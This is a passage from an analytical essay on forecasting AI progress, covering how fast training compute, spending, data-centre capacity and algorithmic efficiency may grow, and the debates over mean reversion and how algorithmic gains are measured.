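and R is now a calendar year. Epoch AI describes this weight as equal to 1/2 at the reversion date. The formula actually gives e^(−1/2), or 0.61, and reaches 1/2 about 18% later, so a reversion date 12 years away is really about 14 years away. This makes little difference. At the reversion date compute doubles every 9.6 months, when it should double every 11.

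A larger problem is that the projected totals grow 2.8 OOMs a decade in the 2040s and 2050s, and still 2.5 in the 2070s, while a 20-month doubling time gives 1.8. Between 2040 and 2080 the difference adds up to 3.7 OOMs, or almost 5,000-fold. Late reversion dates can't explain the difference, because even in the 18-year scenario the published formula gives only about 2.1 OOMs a decade by 2060. Epoch AI averaged the 20-month rate with its own estimate for the years before 2010, so perhaps its estimated growth was faster than the rounded figure suggests.

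The discrepancy affects the headline result, a projection that training compute will pass 10^34.36 FLOP in August 2046, with a 95% interval from 2039 to 2060. That amount is the median requirement for transformative AI in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which estimated the compute needed by comparison with brains and evolution. If compute instead doubled every 20 months from the projected 2040 level, it would not reach that amount until late 2050.

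For 2025, the median projection was 10^25.90 FLOP, or about 8 × 10²⁵, with a range from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. Epoch AI later estimated Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is six times the median and 3.6 times the top of the range. That estimate already reaches the bottom of the range projected for 2030. Timing may explain some of the miss. If the projection refers to January, six more months of projected growth would raise the median to about 1.5 × 10²⁶ by Grok 4's release in July. The miss would shrink to a factor of three, but Grok 4 would still be above the range.

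This outcome is evidence about the starting level and the fast rate, but it provides little evidence about reversion, because even with a reversion date of 2030, the weight on the fast trend in 2025 is still 0.93. Reaching the 2030 median of 10^28.67 FLOP from Grok 4 requires growth of only 2.7× a year, so compute growth could slow a great deal from 5× and the projection would still be about right.

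Averages across developers can also hide a change at one of them. Each of OpenAI's GPT models had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. OpenAI broke the pattern, while xAI later set the record for training compute.

### Letting the gap close gradually

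The alternative to a date is a half-life, the time in which half the gap between the current rate and the long-run average closes. After t years, the growth rate is

g(t) = m + (g₀ − m) × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. Adding this up over T years gives total growth of

mT + (g₀ − m) × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

The first term is what the input would have grown at its average rate, and the rest is the extra growth while the fast trend fades. For compute that grows 0.70 OOMs a year now and 0.18 in the long run, ten years of growth looks like this:

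| Assumption | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| No reversion | 7.0 OOMs |
| Half-life of 8 years | 5.3 OOMs |
| Half-life of 4 years | 4.3 OOMs |
| Half-life of 2 years | 3.3 OOMs |
| Immediate reversion | 1.8 OOMs |

Going from a half-life of two years to one of eight multiplies the final amount by about a hundred. A half-life of h years eventually leads to the same level as a sudden reversion after h / ln 2 years, or about 1.44h, so a half-life of four years corresponds to a sudden reversion after 5.8 years. This conversion allows a forecast that uses a half-life to be compared with one that uses a date.

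Business forecasters have long used the same idea under the name damped trend. They multiply the trend by a number slightly below 1 in each period. For example, a half-life of four years means multiplying the excess growth by 0.84 each year. In the standard version, the long-run growth rate is zero, so the forecast eventually goes flat. The method has a good record in forecasting competitions, though these mostly cover business and economic series over horizons of months or a few years. That record is a reason to damp a trend by default, but it doesn't establish a half-life for AI compute over a decade.

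National growth rates provide a longer test. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2013) compared countries' growth in income per person across successive decades from 1950 to 2010, with up to 142 countries in each comparison. A country that grew one percentage point faster than others in one decade grew only about 0.3 points faster in the next. Growth in one decade explained between 6% and 13% of the variation in growth in the following one.

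Under the decay formula, keeping 0.3 of the gap after ten years means a half-life of 10 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.3), or 5.8 years. Estimates for individual pairs of decades range from 0.38 to 0.21, giving half-lives of about seven to four and a half years. This conversion is rough because a decade's growth includes some luck that disappears at once, which the regression can't separate from a fast trend that fades. The formula would also leave only 0.09 of the gap after another decade, whereas Pritchett and Summers found between 0.10 and 0.31, so some of the advantage lasted longer than a single half-life implies.

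They used these regressions to question forecasts for China, where income per person had grown 9.7% a year. Their decade-by-decade version predicted growth of 5.0% a year from 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% a year in the following decade. Compounded to 2033, those rates give a Chinese economy of $21 trillion, against $60 trillion if the old rate continued.

Pritchett and Summers also found that growth tends to fall suddenly and by a lot. A smooth formula can still describe expected growth, because sudden drops at unpredictable times average out to a smooth decline. Suppose a fast trend has the same chance of ending every year, and growth goes straight to its average when it does. The expected growth rate then follows the half-life formula, and a half-life of four years corresponds to a 16% chance of ending each year.

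Whether growth slows smoothly or suddenly affects the range of outcomes. After four years, compute is growing at 0.44 OOMs a year if the slowdown is smooth. With sudden drops, it is equally likely to be growing at 0.70 or 0.18. A forecaster who reports only the smooth path will be about right on average but too confident. AI chip sales look more like the sudden version so far, since their growth dropped sharply after 2023.

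A forecast that borrows a half-life from economics still needs a long-run average for growth to revert to. Pritchett and Summers could estimate that average from more than a hundred countries, but AI compute has only one short history to estimate it from. In the four-year example, raising the long-run average by 0.1 OOMs a year adds 0.5 OOMs to the ten-year total, which is half the effect of doubling the half-life. The half-life and the long-run average are both guesses, so a forecast should vary both.

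### Finding the limit on each input

A half-life describes how quickly growth slows but not why. A forecaster who can identify what will limit an input's growth can work out when it will slow and often the new growth rate, which need not be a past average.

Training time has the clearest limit. A developer commits to the chips and methods available when a training run starts, so starting later means using better ones. Suppose a developer wants as much effective compute as possible by a fixed release date. A run that lasts L years uses chips and methods that are L years old at release. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate k, effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−kL), which is largest when L = 1/k.

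Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35× a year, for a combined 4.05×. So k is ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, matching the 8.6 months Epoch AI reports. Training time has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

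On the same trend, the training runs of leading developers should last about seven months in late 2026, still short of the limit. Few developers disclose how long their runs take, so it is hard to check whether runs have already stopped getting longer. Once they stop, compute that was growing 5× a year would grow 3.6× a year, unless developers add chips faster to make up for it, which Epoch AI thinks they could do. The limit also depends on another input, algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best run length would be less than six months.

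The time it takes to build things may slow growth in the number of chips. Edelman and Ho (2025), writing for Epoch AI, estimated how long a developer has to wait for more compute at different scales:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
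| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Edelman and Ho argue that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because they can't be sure of the returns. Investors will instead pay for a smaller increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next one. Longer lead times make them wait longer between decisions.

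OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth by around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect lead times to push this to about 2035. The delay is that long because it accumulates with each increase. Going from $15 billion to a trillion takes between five and six increases of 2.2×. If the first takes a year and each one after that takes a third of a year longer than the one before, they take about nine years in total.

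So far, the slowdown has not shown up in OpenAI's spending, which is set to triple in 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5× a year from the end of 2025, a mild slowdown from 3× a year in the two years before.

Developers have also found ways around lead times. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic is renting all of xAI's existing Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025. Renting existing data centres doesn't add to the world's supply of compute, though, so it works only while the leading developers can still raise their share of the world's chips.

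Edelman and Ho did not expect training runs to slow immediately, because developers can move chips from other work to training for a year or two. For a less theoretical path, a forecaster can start from companies' plans. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases its slowdown on OpenAI's compute forecasts and estimates how much that slowdown would delay progress in capabilities.

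The size of the economy limits AI spending. Epoch AI expects capital expenditure on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. If it kept growing 70% a year, it would be ten times as large in 4.3 years, or close to a tenth of world output. At the 118% growth that the largest technology companies reported for the third quarter, that would take three years. AI would have to transform the economy before spending could reach that scale.

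Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) predicts that growth in training compute will slow after 2028. Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55× a year, while their cost was growing 2.35× a year and would reach $140 billion by 2028. He considers that cost borderline plausible. The trend implies $770 billion for 2030, which is probably not plausible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as chips' performance per dollar improves, about 1.4× a year. The computing power of the largest systems would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

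A commenter on the post argued that this overstates the slowdown because chip factories would keep expanding and chip makers would accept lower profits, so compute might still grow 1.56× a year. Nesov replied that cutting chip makers' margins saves at most 60% of the cost and can happen only once, which takes less than three years off the 22. They disagree about the long-run rate but agree that it has to come from the inputs that can still grow. The method used here also assumes this, so once spending is flat, compute grows only through price-performance.

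Developers may run out of financing well before the size of the economy limits their spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital expenditure of five large technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they have to borrow, issue shares or use their savings. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital the main bottleneck in building AI infrastructure, citing a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a possible total of $7 trillion by 2030.

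Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's experience that investors were willing to pay before they saw the returns, contrary to what Edelman and Ho expected. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue when it announced the plan. Much of this money was in place before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

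But larger companies backed most of that lending. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of it. Most of the backed debt pays 5.75% interest, while investors wanted 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without backing, which is also last in line for repayment. Lenders are also releasing the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they have kept some of the caution that Edelman and Ho describe. A smaller cloud company without such backing could well struggle to raise capital while Anthropic does not.

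Revenue is the other source of money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. As long as revenue triples each year, spending on compute can triple too without growing relative to revenue. A financing limit is therefore more likely to appear after revenue growth slows, so forecasters can watch revenue for an early sign of it.

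Electrical power limits compute mostly through lead times. Edelman and Ho note that large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. In the meantime, developers have spread out to find sites that already have a power connection. The data-centre loans for Anthropic cover five sites totalling 1.43 gigawatts, which different companies are building in parallel. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, so power did not stop the leading developer then, but a tenth or a hundredth gigawatt may be harder to find. If OpenAI could get no more power, its compute could still grow at perhaps 1.3× a year, on recent figures, as it replaced old chips with more efficient ones.

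### Whether an old trend is likely to last

People have long predicted the end of fast trends, often too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, 2026) collects examples. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Official forecasts repeatedly showed solar installations leveling off, but they kept growing. In early 2026, a Wharton team fitted flattening curves to AI capability data, and the next model released was well above their forecast.

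Alexander accepts that every exponential trend ends, but argues that this doesn't help predict when. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI scaling to 2019, so it should continue for another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two years.

The number comes from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's total duration. If a trend has lasted t years, the probability that it ends within the next s years is s/(t + s), which here is 2/9. The median remaining duration is seven years. The average is infinite because the distribution has such a long tail, although Alexander also calls seven years the average.

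The result depends on when the trend began. If it began in 2010, when training compute started to double every six months, it is 16 years old and has an 11% chance of ending within two years. Chip sales have grown about 2.5× a year for less than three years, and using that start date raises the chance to over 40%. The rule doesn't determine which start date to use, and someone who expects AI progress to continue can always pick an earlier one.

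National growth rates allow a rough test of Lindy's law on cases that were not chosen to illustrate it. Suppose a country has grown unusually fast for exactly ten years, and its growth falls to the average when the fast spell ends. Lindy's law implies that the spell will last for an average of 69% (ln 2) of the next decade. Pritchett and Summers found that countries kept only about 30% of their extra growth. Part of the gap is due to luck in the first decade, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that Lindy's law overstates how long fast economic growth lasts.

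The two approaches can give very different forecasts, as they did for China. By 2013 China had grown rapidly for about 35 years, and Lindy's law would have given a 64% chance of another twenty years of rapid growth. In Pritchett and Summers' regressions, another twenty years at 9% was three standard deviations above the forecast.

Alexander offers Lindy's law only for trends that nobody understands, and says it is better to model the process when possible. AI spending can be modeled. Seven more years of 70% annual growth would multiply it by 41, to a third or more of world output, so the trend's seven-year age isn't enough to make that the default forecast. The law makes more sense for inputs with no known limit nearby, such as the discovery of better training methods. Alexander's examples are still a good warning for anyone who sets a reversion date close to the present with no particular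 limit in mind.

### When growth reverts upwards

When an input is growing more slowly than usual, mean reversion raises the forecast. The same decay formula applies when g₀ is below m. It returns the growth rate to average but does not recover the growth lost in the meantime. If growth slowed only because a project was late, the level may catch up too, which requires above-average growth for a while.

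The largest AI data centres may be about to do this. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In June 2026 it projected that Colossus 2 would take the record in July with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and that nothing much larger would open until the second half of 2027. Its latest estimate for Colossus 2 is 1.5 million, which puts the site further ahead of the trend and gives even less reason to expect a new record soon.

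A forecaster who measured growth between mid-2026 and mid-2027 might therefore find none. But much larger sites are already under construction. Epoch AI expects one in Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch calls this a "reversion to trend". But the fitted line will be at about 5.2 million by then, so Hyperion would still be nearly 30% below it.

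This forecast is believable because the sites exist and Epoch AI can follow their progress in satellite images and permits. Without such evidence, a forecaster has no good reason to expect missed growth to come back. Epoch AI warns that new sites are more likely to open late than early. If Hyperion took a year longer and nothing bigger opened first, the record in January 2029 would be about a fifth of the trend, and it would be hard to still call the shortfall a delay.

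## Estimating the algorithmic-efficiency input

Forecasters can count chips, data centres and budgets from records, but improvements in training methods leave no such records. Researchers instead infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models' performance with the compute used to train them, so every estimate depends on the choice of tests, models and statistical method. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that published rates of improvement differ by an order of magnitude.

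### Fixing a level of performance

The usual procedure is to fix a level of performance, find the least compute that reached it at successive dates, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that compute. The slope gives the gain in OOMs a year, and dividing 3.6 by that slope gives the halving time in months. Here are some invented test scores:

| Training compute | Score with 2024 methods | Score with 2026 methods |
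|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 40 | 50 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 | 60 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 60 | 70 |

Reaching a score of 50 took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024 and 10²³ FLOP in 2026, a tenfold drop in two years. That is 3.2× a year, or a halving every 7.2 months. The same table shows that a developer who used 10²⁴ FLOP in both years gained ten points. Both figures measure the same improvement, because a tenfold increase in compute would also have raised the score by ten points.

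Converting one reading into the other requires knowing how much the score rises with compute. If a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by only five points, the same ten-point gain would equal the effect of a hundredfold increase, and the rate would be 10× a year instead of 3.2×. Much of the disagreement between recent estimates comes from differences in this slope.

Tracking the model that reaches each capability level with the least training compute requires few assumptions, but there are rarely more than a handful of such models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. The alternative, fitting a statistical model to all the available systems, uses more data, but the result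 depends on the form of the model, which may assume, for instance, that every developer has equally good methods at any given time.

### Estimates up to 2024

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) collected records from fields such as chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning. It found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. The data were noisy but suggested that algorithms could keep improving at a pace comparable to chips.

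*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown, gave the first widely used estimate of efficiency gains in neural networks. It tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, on the image-recognition test ImageNet. By 2019 that compute had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra's report on biological anchors drew on this figure, and *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses it as a historical rate. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* instead fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and found a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The two methods therefore gave rates of 1.7× and 2.5× a year for the same test in the same decade.

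For language, *Algorithmic progress in language models* used 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured performance by how well each predicted text. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain over the period. The original interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year, close to the 2× to 6× in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A later calculation with updated data gives a far wider interval, from 1.5× to 64× a year.

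Parker Whitfill, an economist who has studied the same data, objected to the assumption that all developers are equally efficient. Developers with better methods may also have more compute, so the statistical model's estimate of one effect can include some of the other. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

### Estimates since 2025

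Tests of language models become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to track one level of performance for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share methods and data but differ in size. On average, ten times more compute raised capability by 0.39 units. After subtracting the effect of compute, they found that the best models improved by 0.30 units a year. A year of this progress was therefore worth 0.30/0.39 = 0.77 OOMs of compute, or about 6×.

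The weak point in this estimate is the slope of 0.39. Using the slope from the Llama 2 models alone gives 4× a year, and using the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Across the model families, estimates range from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes capability scores from the company Artificial Analysis and, for each score level, fits a line through the models that reached it with the least training compute to date. The lines cover 2023 to 2025 and have a median slope of 16× a year, while an average with subjective weights is about 60×. One level gives a rate of 30,000×, so the median is the safer summary. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which critics considered unusually wasteful of compute, lowers the weighted average to 44× but does not change the median.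 Scher's own forecast is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a larger sample, 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression separates progress shared by all developers from the advantages of individual companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the reduction was roughly 3.5× a year.

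Experiments give lower rates than these comparisons of released models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* retrained old and new designs at small scale, extrapolated to 2023 compute, and estimated a gain of 2.1× a year since 2012. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used results from a public contest to train a small model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. With data and model size held constant, compute efficiency had improved 1.6× a year since 2019, and better use of data raised that to about 2.2×. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found that the two together gave a gain of 1.57× a year.

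| Estimate | What improved | Gain a year | OOMs a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 0.23 | none given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 0.45 | 1.5–64× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 0.32 | none given |
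| Ho and colleagues | Capability of the best models | 6× | 0.77 | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) | 1.2 | 2–200× for a forecast of 20× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | 3.5× | 0.54 | none given |
| Gundlach | Small models, 2019–2026, data held constant | 1.6× | 0.21 | none given |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025, data included | 1.57× | 0.20 | 1.49–1.65× |

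The ranges are not comparable, because Patel and Han's is one standard deviation either side of their estimate and covers only the noise in their experiments, while Scher's is a personal judgement about the future.

In a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho, lead author on both *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gave his own best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. His guess includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Most of the estimates in the table mainly reflect pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because developers publish little about the compute used in later stages.

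### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's rate describes catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Frontier progress is the extra capability that a leading developer gets from better methods at the largest scale. Measuring it would require training a very large model with old methods, which nobody has a reason to do.

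Catch-up progress is usually faster than progress at the frontier. Latecomers know that the goal is possible, can often read how others reached it, and can train on the output of the leading models. Mertens and colleagues measured both kinds of progress in the same data. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and 8,000-fold when small developers were included. But at the frontier, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, which was enough to explain the whole improvement in the best score.

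The same regression suggests another reason catch-up rates are high. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency need 41 times less compute than those at the 10th. A catch-up estimate keeps only the most efficient model at each date. As developers release more models, the most efficient one tends to be further from the average, so the minimum compute needed falls even if typical methods have not improved.

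The frontier result may already be out of date, because the data end in March 2025 and contain few of the models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving over the following year without much growth in training compute, and its *AI software progress* lists an analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Better methods must have accounted for more of the improvement in that period.

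The estimate also depends on the choice of task. Reasoning training improved results on difficult science and mathematics questions about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress rises from 7.5-fold to 11-fold when they replace MMLU-Pro with hard mathematics problems. Some test gains are also misleading because developers tune their models to the tests. A forecaster who wants to predict economically useful work should probably lower any rate based on test scores slightly, though nobody knows by how much.

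The right rate depends on the question. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how long governments could control dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters, and uses a range of 3× to 60× a year. Catch-up progress is the right quantity for that question because the danger is that someone reproduces a known capability on a small cluster. Using 60× to forecast what the largest training run will achieve would be a serious mistake.

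### Better data and copied models

At Ho's rate of 10× a year, a model from late 2024 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, from early 2019. Ho points out that the designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Much of it may come from data. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and data produced by paid experts and other models, and they spend billions of dollars a year on data.

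In Patel and Han's experiments, switching from 2019 to 2025 data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the older training recipe to the newer one had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. They warn that careful filtering probably helps small models like theirs more than large ones. A large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text, and filtering too strictly leaves it with too little training data.

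Their figures also show that improvements overlap, so multiplying the published gains from individual tricks will overstate this input. Multiplying 12 by 3.7 gives 44, but the combined gain of 1.57× a year amounts to only 15-fold over six years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found the same overlap among changes to network design. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7×, but all the changes together delivered 7.9×.

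Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, produces some of the largest efficiency gains. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance for 3% of its training compute. That is a 33-fold gain if the large model's training compute isn't counted. But someone has to train the large model first, so distillation helps developers catch up to the frontier much more than it helps them advance it.

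Algorithmic efficiency also affects the prices customers pay. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5× to 10× a year, and attributes about 3× a year to algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. This figure measures how fast the cost of running a model falls, which includes savings from replacing a bigger model with a smaller one. Despite the similar value, it is not the familiar 3× for language models, and multiplying training compute by it would mix two different quantities.

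### Gains that grow with scale

In the invented table at the start of this section, the new methods need a tenth of the compute at every scale, but the savings from real methods can vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced after 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolation puts its advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

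The transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data account for 88% of the measured progress, counted in orders of magnitude. Everything else in the analysis added only a factor of 2.6. Much of the apparently steady progress could therefore come from two inventions whose benefits grew as developers trained bigger models.

In that case, the rate depends on the method used for comparison. A series of ever larger modern transformers improves 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but shows no annual improvement against a standard transformer, because its advantage stays constant at twofold. A forecaster who estimates how capability rises with compute from today's transformers has already included their advantage at large scale, so adding the 63% would count it twice. For a forecast that starts from today, the relevant gain is the improvement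 over today's methods at the scale developers will reach.

Because of scale dependence, this input also depends on how fast compute grows. The 63% figure is based on compute growing 4.1× a year, which works out to about 0.35 OOMs of apparent algorithmic progress per OOM of compute. If compute growth slowed to 1.4× a year, as Nesov expects once budgets stop rising, the same ratio would give 12% a year, even if researchers found new ideas as fast as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them, so capability eventually stops improving if compute stops growing.

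The evidence for scale dependence comes from small experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, so a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the 352-fold figure a lot. The reconstructed gain is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

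Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion mostly from published work. Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined 3.5× gain in a small model, while those that need large scale had delivered 10× to 50× or more. But Gundlach found that the winning tricks in the training contest worked about equally well on two sizes of model, and slightly better on the smaller. Contestants chose the tricks for the smaller model, so this result does not rule out larger effects elsewhere, but it shows that many improvements do not grow with scale.

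### Byrnes's critique and the replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws a stronger conclusion from these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Byrnes argues that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, improvements to the learning algorithm have probably added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes accepts that models have improved for other reasons, including better data, longer inputs and reasoning training, but argues that none of these supports the claim of a steady exponential in training efficiency.

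Byrnes considers the eight-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models* largely an artefact of scale. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained bigger ones, the paper's method would still show algorithmic progress, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute.

One reply questioned whether the method would make this mistake, because the data include many models from after 2018, of different sizes and dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should find no progress. This is right in principle, but newer models are also usually larger, so the data cannot separate the effects of date and size well. Ho, whose paper Byrnes was criticising, accepts that scale-dependent gains probably explain an important part of the measured rate.

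In the first version of the post, Byrnes estimated the gain from better learning algorithms at 3–5×. A commenter objected that the evidence was too narrow because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested only a few changes, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use about fifteen others between them. One of these, an optimiser called Muon, might be worth 2× alone. A member of the paper's team replied that the team had aimed to explain progress only up to 2023. Byrnes then raised the estimate to 10×, partly in response to the comments. The remaining disagreement is largely about what to include. A capability forecast should include better data and reasoning training in the input, whether or not they count as algorithms.

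Byrnes's point about double counting is more useful to a forecaster. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed that algorithmic progress is about 4× a year, and Byrnes suspects that this includes work on making the hardware run well. Suppose a developer buys more chips, utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because of communication delays, and engineers bring it back to 60%. A forecast that assumes constant utilisation already includes this 1.5× gain. The same applies to software that lets new chips calculate with less precise numbers, because the chips' rated speed already reflects the gain. A commenter's figures show utilisation between 30% and 55% in published large runs from 2019 to 2025, which supports the suspicion that such work mostly prevents losses.

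As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It can train a model to match GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9× a year. The split is a guess, but the total fits the small-scale experiments much better than it fits 10× a year.

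### Whether algorithmic progress has a long-run average

Older fields have longer records of algorithmic progress than language models do. In linear programming, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources, better algorithms halved the computation needed about every 13 months for 21 years. Efficiency therefore rose 1.9× a year, or almost 700,000-fold in total. The record at least shows that a field can sustain this pace for two decades.

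The rate is also close to those from ImageNet (1.7× a year) and the small-scale language experiments (1.6× to 2.2×). This similarity is weak evidence that algorithms naturally improve by a little under 2× a year and that anything faster will revert to that rate, because the series measure different things and researchers tend to keep long records in fields that have made progress. Linear programming also had stable problems to solve, whereas AI developers keep changing what they want their models to do.

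The language-model record is too uneven to settle the question. The reconstruction in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an efficiency gain of 1.58× a year from 2012 to 2023 for models of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. From 2019 to 2023, after the transformer, the total gain is only 2.85×, or 1.3× a year. Gundlach's contest data imply 1.6× a year for the same four years, so the reconstruction is probably missing some improvements. Even so, a ten-year average can depend heavily on whether it includes one big invention. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found no clear slowdown after the transformer, but growing scale could have hidden one.

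Algorithmic progress could slow down or speed up. Developers can filter a fixed stock of web text only so far, and Patel and Han do not know whether text written by AI can replace it. Scale-dependent gains will slow if growth in training compute slows, and researchers also need compute to test new ideas. But another invention like the transformer, or AI systems that speed up research, could push the rate above any in the record. The evidence does not establish a stable mean for this input, so the older series are better used as a plausible slower rate than as a level to which progress must return.

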